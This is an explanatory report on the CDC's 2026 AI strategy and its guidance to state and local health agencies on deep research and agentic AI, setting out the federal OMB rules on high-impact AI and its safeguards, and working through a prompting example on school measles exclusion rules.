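# The CDC's 2026 AI strategy and its support for agentic AI in public health

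## What the CDC published and what agentic AI is

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the national public health agency of the United States. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and is headquartered in Atlanta. It tracks diseases, investigates outbreaks, runs reference laboratories and publishes health recommendations. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, the agency describes its mission as protecting health, saving lives and strengthening "the nation's resilience against health threats".

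The CDC has little power to give orders inside a state. State legislatures decide which vaccines schoolchildren need and which diseases doctors must report. State, tribal, local and territorial public health agencies ("state and local agencies" for short) do most of the daily work, and the CDC supports them with grants, laboratory services, shared data systems and advice. The advice matters because a small county health department cannot test every new piece of software itself. Travis Hoppe, then the CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that guidance on AI was "one of the number one asks" from state and local agencies (*CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*, 2026).

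Health departments have few other sources of guidance on AI. In the Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026), the lawyer Meghan Mead wrote that they work in "an opaque and confusing legal environment", with no comprehensive federal law on AI and little money for AI projects. Advice from the CDC can therefore influence them even when it isn't binding. Mead also expected the departments with the most resources to benefit most from it.

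### The release of March 2026

On 12 March 2026 the CDC published its first AI strategy, along with two guidance documents for state and local agencies.

The CDC's *AI Strategy* covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 (October 2025 to September 2030). It is mainly a plan for the agency's own use of AI, under four headings: faster adoption, governance and public trust, data platforms, and workforce. One objective is to evaluate, pilot and, where appropriate, deploy agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little direction between steps.

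The CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* is a short web page of advice on when and how to use agentic AI for research. It covers only deep research tools, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. It gives state and local agencies no advice on agents that update databases or contact patients.

The CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* covers more familiar uses of AI, such as drafting, summarising and translating text. The CDC offers its principles as a model and states that they "are not requirements" for state and local agencies. Both guidance documents draw on the CDC's own experience. The agency also took comments from outside partners, including a working group of the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, according to Rogers's 2026 CDC slides, *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*. Before that, the CDC and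 its partner charity, the CDC Foundation, had assessed what state and local agencies knew about AI and what worried them, according to the CDC's *Collaborating with Partners*. Another document, on disclosing the use of generative AI in scientific work, also came out in 2026.

Press accounts of the release date differ by a day, but Thursday 12 March 2026 is the better-supported date. FedScoop, which interviewed Hoppe for its story, reported a Thursday release, and its front page on Tuesday 17 March showed the story as 14 hours old, which makes that Thursday the 12th. ExecutiveGov's *CDC Unveils AI Strategy to Improve Operations, Disease Detection & Response* dates the strategy to the Friday, after the agentic guidance. In its generative AI guidance, the CDC counts its AI tools "as of March 11, 2026", which fits a release the next day but does not prove it. The strategy's web page may have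 gone up slightly later than the rest.

### Generative AI, agentic AI and deep research

The CDC uses the definition of artificial intelligence in US law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes plenty of older software. One example from the CDC is TowerScout, which Fawaz (2024) described to a meeting of federal statisticians in *Moving AI Tools into Government*. TowerScout does not generate text, but finds cooling towers in satellite images so that investigators of a Legionnaires' disease outbreak know where to look for the source.

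Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. The text tools run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous quantities of writing to predict what comes next. They write by repeating this prediction. Because a likely continuation is not always true, a model can produce a false statement, or a reference to an article that does not exist, in the same confident tone as a correct answer. This is usually called a hallucination, and it is the main reason the CDC asks for expert review, in which a qualified person checks the output before anyone uses or publishes it.

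The CDC takes its definition of agentic AI from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), agentic AI builds on generative AI but can also "make and adjust plans" when the user has not clearly defined the actions a goal requires. It can also interact with its environment to perform tasks. GAO describes an agent as working in a cycle in which it collects data, evaluates the data to decide what to do next, and acts.

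GAO acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition of an AI agent, and it treats being agentic as a matter of degree. The term can therefore cover very different things. GAO's own examples range from customer service software to self-driving cars, and FedScoop's definition, AI that can "autonomously carry out specific tasks", would include a good deal of ordinary automation. When an official says that an agency uses agentic AI, it helps to find out what the software can do.

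Deep research tools are at the cautious end of that range. They plan and revise their plans as they work, but they act only on search engines and web pages. Several companies sell them, and the CDC evaluated OpenAI's Deep Research in partnership with OpenAI. Hoppe told FedScoop that CDC staff commonly spend three or four hours researching a subject, either to understand an emerging topic or to compile references, and that the tool is meant to speed up this work.

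### A deep research run, step by step

Suppose a state legislature is considering a change to its school vaccination law, and an epidemiologist in the state health department has to find out what exemptions five other states allow. The CDC says deep research suits tasks such as legal and policy scans across jurisdictions. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists the steps of a run in order.

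The epidemiologist first describes the table they want, with the required vaccines and permitted exemptions in each of the five states and the statute behind each entry. They can also choose the sources, for instance by pointing the tool to the websites of the five legislatures. Before it starts, the tool may prompt them to clarify details, such as whether the table should cover private schools and day care, or include pending bills as well as the law in force. These details matter because a wrong assumption at this point affects all the later work.

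The system then proposes a research plan. For this request, the plan might be to find each state's statute, then the health department's regulations, then any changes in the past two years, and finally to fill in the table. The user can edit the plan before the run begins. For example, an epidemiologist who knows that one of the states has recently been in court over its exemptions could add a line about the case.

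Then the search begins, and from this point the process differs from a chatbot's. The language model writes a search query, and the software around it sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates its next step, such as opening one of the pages, and the software fetches the text. This cycle repeats many times. According to *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI trained the original version to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and gave it a web browser and the programming language Python as tools.

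A deep research tool can change its plan in response to what it reads, which is the "adjust" in GAO's definition. Suppose one state's statute provides for a religious exemption, but a news article in the search results reports that a judge has suspended it. A fixed script would copy the statute into the table and go on to the next state. A deep research tool can add a step to search for the ruling, then look up the exemption form that the state's health department currently issues. But if the article doesn't appear in the results, nothing prompts the extra search, and the table will show an exemption that no parent can use, an error that may go unnoticed.

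After reading, the model writes the report from the material it gathered and adds citations. OpenAI also includes a list of sources and a history of the research activity. The epidemiologist can click on each state's entry and compare it with the statute.

The CDC describes such reports as having "transparent reasoning", which is slightly overstated. An activity history shows which steps the tool took. In the original version, a sidebar also summarised the model's chain of thought, the text a model generates before it answers, but a summary leaves things out. Citations show readers where to check a statement, but someone still has to check it.

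Deep Research has also changed since the CDC evaluated it in 2025, when it ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. In 2026 OpenAI moved it to GPT-5.2 and let users restrict a search to particular websites and interrupt a run with questions or new sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. The CDC's advice is therefore based on an earlier version than the one a health department would have opened in the month of the release.

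### What the tool cannot reach, and what it cannot do

Deep research tools work best on publicly accessible material. The CDC advises against using them when the necessary information is behind a paywall or login or in a proprietary system, as with subscription journals, internal portals, electronic health records and surveillance databases. In the vaccination case, a tool could read most statutes, regulations and news reports, but not commentary in a commercial legal database or the state's immunisation registry. It could report that a state permits religious exemptions, but it could find out how many children in a given school district have one only if someone had published the figure.

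OpenAI now lets users upload files and connect other applications as sources, which makes internal data easier to use. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a training page last updated in September 2026, presents combining web and internal sources as a normal use. The obstacle for a health department is then permission. Under the CDC's principle, non-public data may go only into environments the agency has approved, with explicit authorisation and a security and privacy review.

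A chatbot leaves the planning to the user. The epidemiologist would ask about the first state, read the answer, ask about the second, and think of the court case without help. Many chatbots can now search the web too, so the difference is how much work the system does after a single request. OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) presents ordinary search and deep research as two separate ways of using the internet. Both produce text. HHS's *ChatCDC*, an entry in the department's public list of AI uses, states that the output of the CDC's own chatbot has no use until a staff member copies or types it somewhere else.

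Some agents do act on other systems. In GAO's retail example, a generative AI system can answer a question about an order, while an agent could work with other software to process the return. In public health, an agent could open the immunisation registry, mark a child as exempt and email the school. This difference matters a great deal for safety. Experts have a chance to catch a mistake in a deep research report before anyone relies on it. If an agent makes the same mistake in a registry, the record is wrong and the school has the email by the time anyone checks. GAO also warns that many methods of evaluating AI do not suit agents because they do not account for how an agent interacts with the systems around it.

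The CDC's advice to state and local agencies covers only the report-writing tools. The CDC has broader ambitions for itself, and in its strategy it describes "adaptive, goal-driven automation", which could mean either kind.

### From a staff chatbot to a strategy

The CDC dates its adoption of generative AI to 2023, and FedScoop reported its claim to have been the first federal agency to give ChatGPT to all of its workers that year. In its own account of the chatbot, the CDC repeats the claim to have been first but gives no year. Slides that Nadia Fawaz, a technology fellow at the CDC, presented on 2 May 2024 suggest a more gradual start. The agency began 15 pilot projects in November 2023 and issued internal guidance on generative AI on 6 February 2024, after receiving about 500 comments from reviewers. The chatbot was a CDC system on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, separate from the public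 ChatGPT website, and the agency planned to test it in pilots before opening it to everyone. Fawaz's slides listed it under "general availability". The first pilots therefore seem to date from 2023, and the whole staff may have gained access some months later.

The CDC built a separate system for data security. Public AI services may reuse what people type into them, and Alan Sim, the CDC's chief data officer, wanted staff to experiment "safely, within CDC boundaries", according to FedScoop's *CDC’s generative AI pilots include school closure tracking, website updates*. The early tests were modest. In one, Fawaz reported, the model sorted 435 public comments on proposed CDC rules into support and opposition, and classified 77 per cent correctly.

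Fawaz also showed the outline of an AI strategy, marked as a "pre-decisional draft". Its four parts were adopting AI, making it trustworthy, investing in data and technology, and building capacity. Sim hoped the finished strategy would be out by early summer 2024, but it took almost two years longer. The orders Fawaz cited came from the Biden administration, while the published strategy follows President Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14179, as well as two 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office.

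The four pillars of the 2026 strategy are the four parts of the draft under new names. The principles for using generative AI changed more. The CDC's 2024 internal guidance had six, including "fairness and equity." The CDC describes the six it published in 2026 as an adaptation of that guidance, but they omit "fairness and equity" and add "mission alignment."

HHS (2025) released its department-wide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* on 4 December 2025. Its pillars cover governance, infrastructure, workforce, research, and the modernisation of care and public health. Under the slogan "OneHHS", the department wants its divisions, including the CDC, to share computing power, data and models instead of each building its own as before. The strategy also describes a governance board of senior leaders, which is to meet at least twice a year, and two controls that apply to the CDC. The first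 is the use-case inventory, a list of AI uses that each federal agency must publish every year. The second is a set of minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, the federal category for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These safeguards include testing before deployment, independent review and a way to shut the system down if it does not comply.

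By then HHS had also made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department. Rogers lists four AI tools for CDC staff in 2026: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and the CDC's own chatbot.

Hoppe played down the novelty of the CDC's strategy, telling FedScoop that the agency had used AI "for decades" and that the document was more of a "formalization of the policy". That is a fair description of the overall structure, since the agency had sketched it by 2024 and had been using AI tools throughout. It fits the agentic part less well, because the 2024 draft outline did not mention agents and the evaluation of Deep Research came only in 2025. The CDC has also become more open about its guidance. In 2024 it declined to give FedScoop a copy of its generative AI guidance, but two years later it was publishing advice on the same subject for every health department in the country.

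### Who runs AI at the CDC

Hoppe had been acting chief AI officer since April 2025, after earlier posts in data science at the CDC and in AI research policy at the White House. The appointment became public that summer in CDO Magazine's *CDC Names Travis Hoppe as Acting Chief AI Officer* (2025). Hoppe left within weeks of the strategy's release. GovCIO Media & Research's *CDC’s AI Strategy Embraces Speed, Flexibility*, an interview about the new strategy, called Hoppe the "outgoing" AI chief, and by the end of March Curran, managing editor of the trade publication MeriTalk, had reported the resignation. In a farewell post, Hoppe listed the CDC's guidance on deep research as one of the agency's firsts in the federal government.

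The CDC does not appear to have announced a successor. Ben Rogers presented the strategy and the guidance in the 2026 slides as acting deputy chief AI officer. Clark Minor, the chief information officer at HHS, the CDC's parent department, was also its acting chief AI officer when HHS released its own strategy. The CDC also has a new director, Erica Schwartz, whom the Senate narrowly confirmed in August 2026 (Miranda, 2026, *CDC gets a new chief as agency faces questions over its direction*). She takes over with about four years left in the CDC's AI strategy.

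## What the strategy commits the CDC to do

The strategy Schwartz inherits has 17 objectives under four pillars. Many start with verbs like "foster", "promote" and "leverage", so it would be hard to show that the CDC had failed to meet them. A few name something an outsider can look for, such as a published guide. Others restate laws and White House instructions that the CDC would have to follow even without a strategy.

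### The four pillars

Pillar 1 is about using AI in public health work. The CDC intends to develop and validate AI to prevent, detect and respond to infectious diseases, to build AI into workflows where it can reduce administrative work, and to form partnerships with companies, universities and other parts of government. Pillar 1 does not name a specific disease, workflow or partner. It also includes the objective on agentic AI.

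Pillar 2, on governance and public trust, is the easiest to check. The CDC promises to publish AI resources for state and local agencies, and it released two along with the strategy. It also promises to apply controls to outside companies' AI systems in proportion to their risk, ensure compliance with federal security and privacy law, and review its own policies.

In a footnote to this pillar, the CDC cites the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in support of "rigorous standards of transparency and accountability". The framework is voluntary, and the CDC does not commit to following it. Under its four functions, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks (govern), works out how a particular system could do harm (map), tests for that harm (measure) and acts on the results (manage). For software that looks for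 outbreaks, this would mean asking how many missed outbreaks the CDC could tolerate, and then counting them.

Under Pillar 3, the CDC wants to use shared data platforms to give its own programmes and state and local agencies access to AI tools. It promises to publish information on available AI resources, which anyone can check, and to write internal guidance for staff, which it may not make public. Under Pillar 4, which covers the workforce, the CDC plans to expand training for particular roles, recruit through fellowships and agree on common practices with other HHS divisions. It does not state how many people it has trained so far, so outsiders could not measure the expansion.

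### The agentic objective

The CDC states that it will "evaluate, pilot, and, where appropriate, deploy" agentic AI. It could meet the first commitment by evaluating an agent and deciding against it, and it had already evaluated Deep Research before the strategy came out. A pilot goes further because staff use the system for real work, though only on a small scale. The CDC does not state who decides whether deployment is "appropriate" or by what standard, so the wording allows it to deploy agents throughout the agency or not at all.

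Kelley (2026) reported in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* that HHS wants to use the pilot to learn how staff use more sophisticated AI and what it would take to deploy it widely. Under federal AI policy, a pilot can also be exempt from some safety rules.

Under the objective, the CDC wants agents to make better use of public health data, support research, make data easier to share and combine, and give people access to it sooner. A deep research tool can help with research, but it cannot combine two surveillance databases or get laboratory results to a state faster, which takes software with access to the CDC's own systems. These purposes therefore suggest that the CDC wants agents to do more than write reports.

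The objective also describes agentic systems that "surpass traditional models in flexibility and decision-making". The CDC offers no evidence for this and does not define "traditional models". The term could mean statistical models that forecast influenza, programs that follow fixed rules, or chatbots, and each comparison would need a different test. Greater flexibility is plausible, since an agent can change its plan partway through a task, but this does not mean it makes better decisions. Flexibility can also make any improvement in decisions harder to verify, because the system may take different steps each time it is tested.

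Read more charitably, the sentence may describe the agents the CDC wants, so that it would use only those that surpass traditional models. That would be a demanding standard, since the agency would have to test each agent against the existing method first. But the CDC mentions no such comparison. The strategy's two footnotes cite policy documents and the NIST framework, and neither contains results for agents.

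### The laws that already apply

The CDC lists four laws under Pillar 2. One is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, under which the CDC will treat AI systems in its enterprise architecture as federal information systems. This means the agency assesses the security risks, applies controls, has an official authorise the system and keeps monitoring it. Another, the Privacy Act, restricts how agencies disclose records that they retrieve by a person's name or identifying number, and gives people the right to see and correct their records. A third, the E-Government Act, requires a privacy assessment for many systems that hold identifiable information.

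The fourth law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the CDC will follow "where applicable". HIPAA mainly governs healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, and it lets them report cases of disease to public health authorities. Once the CDC has the data, other laws often determine how it is protected.

Congress did not write any of these laws with AI agents in mind. They substantially limit which data an agent can access and who else can see it, but they do much less to establish whether an agent ranks outbreaks correctly, so the CDC has to look to the White House for that.

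### High-impact AI and its safeguards

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* on 3 April 2025. Most of this memorandum, known as M-25-21, urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also contains the strictest rules that apply to the CDC's use of AI. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so a later administration can withdraw it, just as M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

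OMB considers AI high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to jobs, housing, education, insurance and similar programmes
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
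- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. Some relate to the CDC's work, such as diagnosing patients and handling dangerous biological agents. Outbreak detection isn't on the list, so the CDC has to apply the general definition of high-impact to it.

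Systems with this label need seven safeguards. Before a system goes into use, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor keeps the model secret, staff can test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

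The remaining safeguards apply mostly once the system is running. The agency must monitor it for errors and adverse effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, appeal. Users and the public need a way to give feedback. If a high-impact system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

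Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place, with a deadline of 3 April 2026, three weeks after the CDC released its strategy. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) covers the high-impact label and the ending of non-compliant AI. The department planned for all its divisions to apply the safeguards by the deadline, according to Health Law Advisor's *Governing Health AI Development and Adoption*. OMB also told agencies to report every high-impact use individually in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). HHS gave the high-impact label to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*.

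A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year. The memorandum does not cover AI that an agency uses to carry out basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop an AI application for the agency itself.

The third is the pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer (apparently the one at HHS, not the CDC's own) has certified it, people can opt in or out when possible, and staff apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB does not define "limited". The CDC could therefore run an agent on live surveillance data in several states for some months without completing an impact assessment, as long as that officer had certified the pilot.

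### Three cases

The term "principal basis" in the definition is difficult to interpret, and the most detailed official explanation of it comes from federal hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) wrote as director of the Office of Personnel Management that agencies should identify what actually justifies a decision. If an official approves an AI summary of a job application without going back to the documents, the summary is a principal basis for the decision, even though a human signed off on it. If the official reads the documents and can justify the decision from them, the summary generally is not a principal basis. These are the personnel office's views, not OMB rulings, although the office consulted OMB. The reasoning still applies quite well to public health.

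Suppose a CDC epidemiologist uses a deep research tool to find out how long after exposure to measles a dose of vaccine can still prevent the disease. If the epidemiologist reads the studies the tool found and bases the advice on them, the tool's report is not high-impact, because the studies are the justification. But if a hurried reviewer checks only that the report is clear and plausible, and its figure goes into national advice for doctors, the report becomes a principal basis for an action that affects people's health.

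The research exclusion might cover the report in either case. OMB defines applied research as original investigation towards a specific practical aim, and it is debatable whether summarising other people's studies is original. If the CDC decided that it is, the safeguards would not apply even to the careless version.

An agent that ranks outbreak alerts is more likely to be high-impact. Staff might receive 300 unusual signals overnight from emergency departments and laboratories and have time to investigate only 20. They would examine the data behind the top 20 before anyone acted, so human judgement would justify what was done about those alerts. The other 280 would go unexamined only because the agent ranked them low. If one of them were the start of a meningitis outbreak, the agent's output would have been the principal basis for not investigating it. OMB's description of AI risk includes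 this kind of problem, in which a system silently declines to act. Kupor likewise asks for particular attention where AI could remove an applicant from consideration.

If nobody reviews the agent's whole ranked list the same day, the agent should count as high-impact because of its effect on human health and safety. If someone does, the CDC could reasonably reply that the ranking only sets the order of work and that state health departments are watching the same signals.

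An agent that edits case records takes the action itself, and OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions. Whether the definition applies depends on the edit. Correcting the format of a date harms nobody, but an agent might also change a case from "probable" to "confirmed", or merge the records of two people who share a name and birthday. Edits like these could affect whether an outbreak looks large enough for an emergency response, or whether a health worker calls someone who needs treatment. Spot checks would not justify each edit individually, and checking every edit would remove much of the reason for having the agent. If the agent's edits affect such decisions, the CDC would find it hard to avoid the label.

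OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a script that merges records by a fixed rule needs none of the safeguards, while an agent that makes the same merge may need all seven. M-25-21 also does not bind state governments, yet a wrong edit would do most of its harm to individuals in a state's own system, because the case data that states send to the CDC generally carry no names.

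### Rules for buying AI

On the same day, OMB issued a companion memorandum on contracts, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that date. These contracts must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data, or on the system's outputs, without the agency's explicit consent.

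The memorandum also helps the CDC check an agent's work. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. In its independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. To test the agent that ranks alerts, the CDC could hold back several years of old alerts with known outcomes and measure how many real outbreaks the agent ranks near the top. Agencies must also estimate early, as far as practicable, whether a product is likely to have high-impact uses.

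Other terms, including transparent prices and the ability to move data and models elsewhere, are meant to prevent lock-in, where changing suppliers becomes too expensive. HHS has already shown how hard lock-in can be to avoid. Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that the department intended to give the company a no-bid contract so that staff could keep using its Claude model after a $1 deal expired on 31 October. OMB's memorandum does not ban such contracts, but once staff rely on a product bought at a nominal price, the department is in a weak position to negotiate the next price.

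### No budget, deadlines or metrics

The CDC refers to "clear performance metrics" in its strategy but lists none. It also gives no budget and sets no deadline for any objective. The only dates are the fiscal years, and more than five months of the first had passed when the strategy came out. The CDC calls it a "living" strategy that it will refresh as policy and technology change, so the objectives may be different by 2030.

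OMB requires more than this from large departments, whose AI strategies must include their most important current and planned uses of AI, an assessment of how well prepared they are, and a plan to improve. The requirement applies to HHS but not to the CDC, which is a division of HHS. That may be why the CDC could publish a strategy that doesn't list planned uses or describe how prepared it is now.

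The CDC could have set five-year targets that don't depend on specific AI products, which change quickly. OpenAI, for example, replaced the model behind Deep Research within about a year of the CDC's evaluation. A promise to publish the results of every agent evaluation, or to compare each agent with current practice before deploying it, would still make sense in 2030.

The CDC has also presented its governance objectives in two versions. Under Pillar 2, the slides by Rogers include an objective to develop "operations, governance, and infrastructure to validate and manage risks from AI use", which is missing from the web page. The slides still list only four objectives under this pillar because they combine the objective on security and privacy law with the one on policy reviews. Most of the added wording matches a line in M-25-21 about what departments must plan for. The word "validate"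 is not in that line, and it is the most useful addition because it implies checking that a system works.

It is not clear why the versions differ. The slides mention the published guidance, so they are probably later than the web page, and the CDC may have added the objective after noticing a gap. The slides could also preserve an older draft. The reference to the NIST framework is note 3 on the slides but note 2 on the web page, which suggests that the slides' text came from a version with at least one more note. In either case, the objective most relevant to the safety of agents is missing from the strategy that the public can read.

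### The AI milestones for 2026

The CDC has set measurable targets in a separate plan, its 2023 Public Health Data Strategy, which aims for faster and more complete exchange of health data and has new milestones each year. *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* lists 27, many of them precise. For example, the agency aims to receive data from at least 86 per cent of the country's emergency departments. Three milestones concern AI, but the page gives no status for any of them, so evidence of progress has to come from other sources.

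The CDC has met one of the three milestones, which was to publish generative AI guidance and other resources for state and local agencies. It released the guidance in March, several weeks before it announced the milestone in its 2026 data strategy, which the Network for Public Health Law dates to the end of April.

The strategy also commits the CDC to "establish and/or foster" at least one partnership with an AI provider that gives state and local agencies access to AI, and to explore supplying those agencies with tools at minimal cost. The CDC's work with OpenAI on Deep Research is not such a partnership, because it was an evaluation for the CDC itself. The CDC's page about partners does not name any company that gives state and local agencies access.

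The closest match is the PULSE programme. In July 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated up to 2,000 user licences for public health agencies in ten jurisdictions (CHAI, 2026). Each jurisdiction can enrol up to 200 people for six months, and the pilots were due to begin in the autumn. Participants choose among five kinds of work, including translation, predicting waves of drug use and retrieving clinical data. CHAI tells applicants that agencies must sign a contract allowing the companies to handle protected health information under HIPAA, but do not have to share any.

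PULSE gives state and local agencies the kind of partnership the milestone describes, but the coalition's announcement does not mention the CDC. The CDC could count PULSE toward the milestone only if it had helped in some way that neither side has made public. The word "foster" is loose enough to cover such help, but the CDC has not publicly shown that it met the milestone.

The remaining AI milestone concerns the One CDC Data Platform (1CDP), which brings together surveillance data for the CDC and health departments. By the end of 2026, the CDC wants features ready for AI analysis across at least three data sources, and AI that compares those sources. This could help epidemiologists notice, for example, that emergency visits for fever are rising in a county where laboratory reports are not. The CDC reports that six core data sources are now live on the platform, which is the number in a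 separate milestone on data access, but this does not show that the AI features exist. An agent for combining surveillance data would probably need this platform too, but none of the 27 milestones mentions agentic AI.

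## What the guidance tells state and local agencies

The CDC's most detailed public advice on agentic AI is a web page for state and local agencies. It covers when a deep research tool suits a task, how to word the request and who should check the result. The guidance is voluntary. The CDC calls it an "informational resource" and attaches no penalty or funding condition.

A health department can turn the CDC's advice into rules for its staff, but it would have to decide how strictly to require expert review, because the CDC's wording differs in three places. In its list of conditions, the CDC assumes that an expert will review both the prompt and the output before anyone publishes the output or bases a decision on it. In its prompting advice, it asks agencies only to "consider" such a review. In its principles, it directly instructs agencies to have a qualified reviewer verify the sources,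 facts and conclusions, and to make one person accountable for the final product. The direct instruction is the one to adopt, since the rest of the guidance depends on someone catching the tool's mistakes.

### When to use deep research

Based on its 2025 internal evaluation, the CDC lists five conditions that favour deep research and seven that count against it. It does not rank them or state how many must apply.

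The task should have a clearly defined scope, such as a trend over a set period or a comparison of policies across jurisdictions, because the tool plans its own searches and fills any gap in the request with an assumption. The sources should be open and rich in information, like CDC publications, state statutes, news articles and public dashboards, because the tool can write a long report even when it finds little.

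Deep research is also well suited to quickly synthesizing sources for grant applications, community health assessments and legislative briefings, where much of the work is reading. It also suits first drafts of documents such as health advisories and strategic plans, because colleagues who revise them have more chances to notice errors.

The fifth favourable condition is that an expert can validate the output. This matters because, as OpenAI warned when it launched Deep Research, the tool "can sometimes hallucinate facts in responses or make incorrect inferences". The University of Sydney (2025) article that quoted this warning also mentioned journalists' complaints that the tool missed key details and struggled with recent information. Recent information is usually what a health department needs most in an outbreak.

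Two of the guidance's reasons not to use deep research concern data. The tool cannot read restricted sources, such as subscription journals and surveillance databases, and staff should not give an external tool personal or health information that it could expose.

The CDC also advises against deep research for three kinds of work:

- Work that needs statistical precision or reproducible results, such as calculating disease rates or modelling an outbreak. Two runs of the same request can find different pages and produce different figures.
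- Legal, clinical and ethical decisions, including interpreting laws and issuing clinical guidance. These need a professional who can answer for the decision.
- Comprehensive literature reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search named databases and screen every result against fixed criteria, whereas a deep research tool chooses its own path and cannot read many of the journals.

The last two conditions are about how people use the tool. Vague or contradictory prompts increase the risk of fabrications and gaps. A tight deadline leaves no time to refine the prompt, verify the report and have an expert review it.

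The CDC recommends using deep research to find and summarise material when people make the decisions and have time to check the results. It recommends the tool for legal scans but not for interpreting laws, for literature synthesis but not for a full literature review, and for rapid work but not for urgent work. Summarising a law is hard to separate from interpreting it. Someone who writes "exclusion is optional" in a table has already interpreted a statute, and may have overlooked an exception three sections later.

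Some of the seven conditions are also much easier to fix than others. An epidemiologist can rewrite a vague prompt in ten minutes, but pasting a list of patients into a public chatbot is unsafe however the prompt is worded. A department would do well to treat the conditions on sensitive data and professional judgement as prohibitions and the one on prompts as a reminder.

### Prompting advice and principles

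The CDC advises users to define a prompt's scope and deliverable, including the period, place, topic and format, and to supply a template, such as an empty table. They should break a complex task into smaller prompts, starting with data retrieval and leaving the analysis for later. They should also use the tool's clarifying questions to improve the prompt, and perhaps work on it in an ordinary chatbot first. The CDC also advises them to plan for expert review and save the prompts and outputs.

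The CDC says specific prompts improve reproducibility. They help, but a colleague who reuses a saved prompt may get a different result because the web pages or the model may have changed. It therefore helps to save the report, the date and the model version along with the prompt.

The guidance ends with five principles: mission alignment, human oversight, scientific integrity, disclosure and transparency, and security and privacy. Mission alignment excludes very little, since improving efficiency counts as a public health goal. Scientific integrity is more demanding, requiring outputs to be accurate, free from fabrication and plagiarism, and clear about their limits and uncertainties. The CDC also recommends involving the legal, privacy and policy offices early.

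### An example: measles rules in six states

During a measles outbreak, schools may exclude students who lack proof of immunity, because a person can fall ill up to three weeks after exposure. Suppose an epidemiologist in Utah's health department has a week to compare the exclusion rules in Arizona, California, Colorado, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah. Legislators will use the comparison to discuss whether to require exclusion.

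The task meets the five favourable conditions. It covers one disease, six states and the law on a given date, and states publish their statutes and regulations. The comparison is a first draft for a briefing, and a week leaves time for review. The only difficulty is the condition on professional judgement, because the epidemiologist knows measles but is not a lawyer. The tool should therefore find and quote the rules, and the department's lawyer should explain what they mean.

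The table has to show whether officials may exclude students or must do so. In an older article, Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that California allowed schools to exclude unvaccinated students when there was good cause to believe they had been exposed. Arizona required schools and health authorities to keep such students out during outbreaks. In some states, the state epidemiologist or health commissioner has a general power to order certain procedures and uses it to remove children from school. A statute like that might not mention measles at all, so a search for "measles exclusion" could miss it. The epidemiologist could write this prompt for the first state:

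> Find the Arizona statutes and regulations in force on 1 December 2026 that allow or require officials to keep students without proof of measles immunity out of school during an outbreak. Include general powers of health officials that they could use for this. Use only official Arizona state websites. For each rule, fill in a table row showing who decides, whether the wording is "may" or "must", what triggers exclusion, how long it lasts, and whether it covers students with a vaccine exemption. In each cell, quote the rule and link to the section. If you find nothing, write "not found" and list the pages you searched. Do not recommend a policy.

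The prompt covers one state because the CDC advises splitting complex tasks, and some evidence from legal research supports this. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. On a set of 24 questions, Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, answered 66 per cent correctly when asked about all the states at once and 83 per cent when asked about three at a time. Half of the 24 answers changed, so about eight went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Another commercial tool, Westlaw AI, gave the same answers either way. Splitting the task therefore probably helps, but the answers still need checking.

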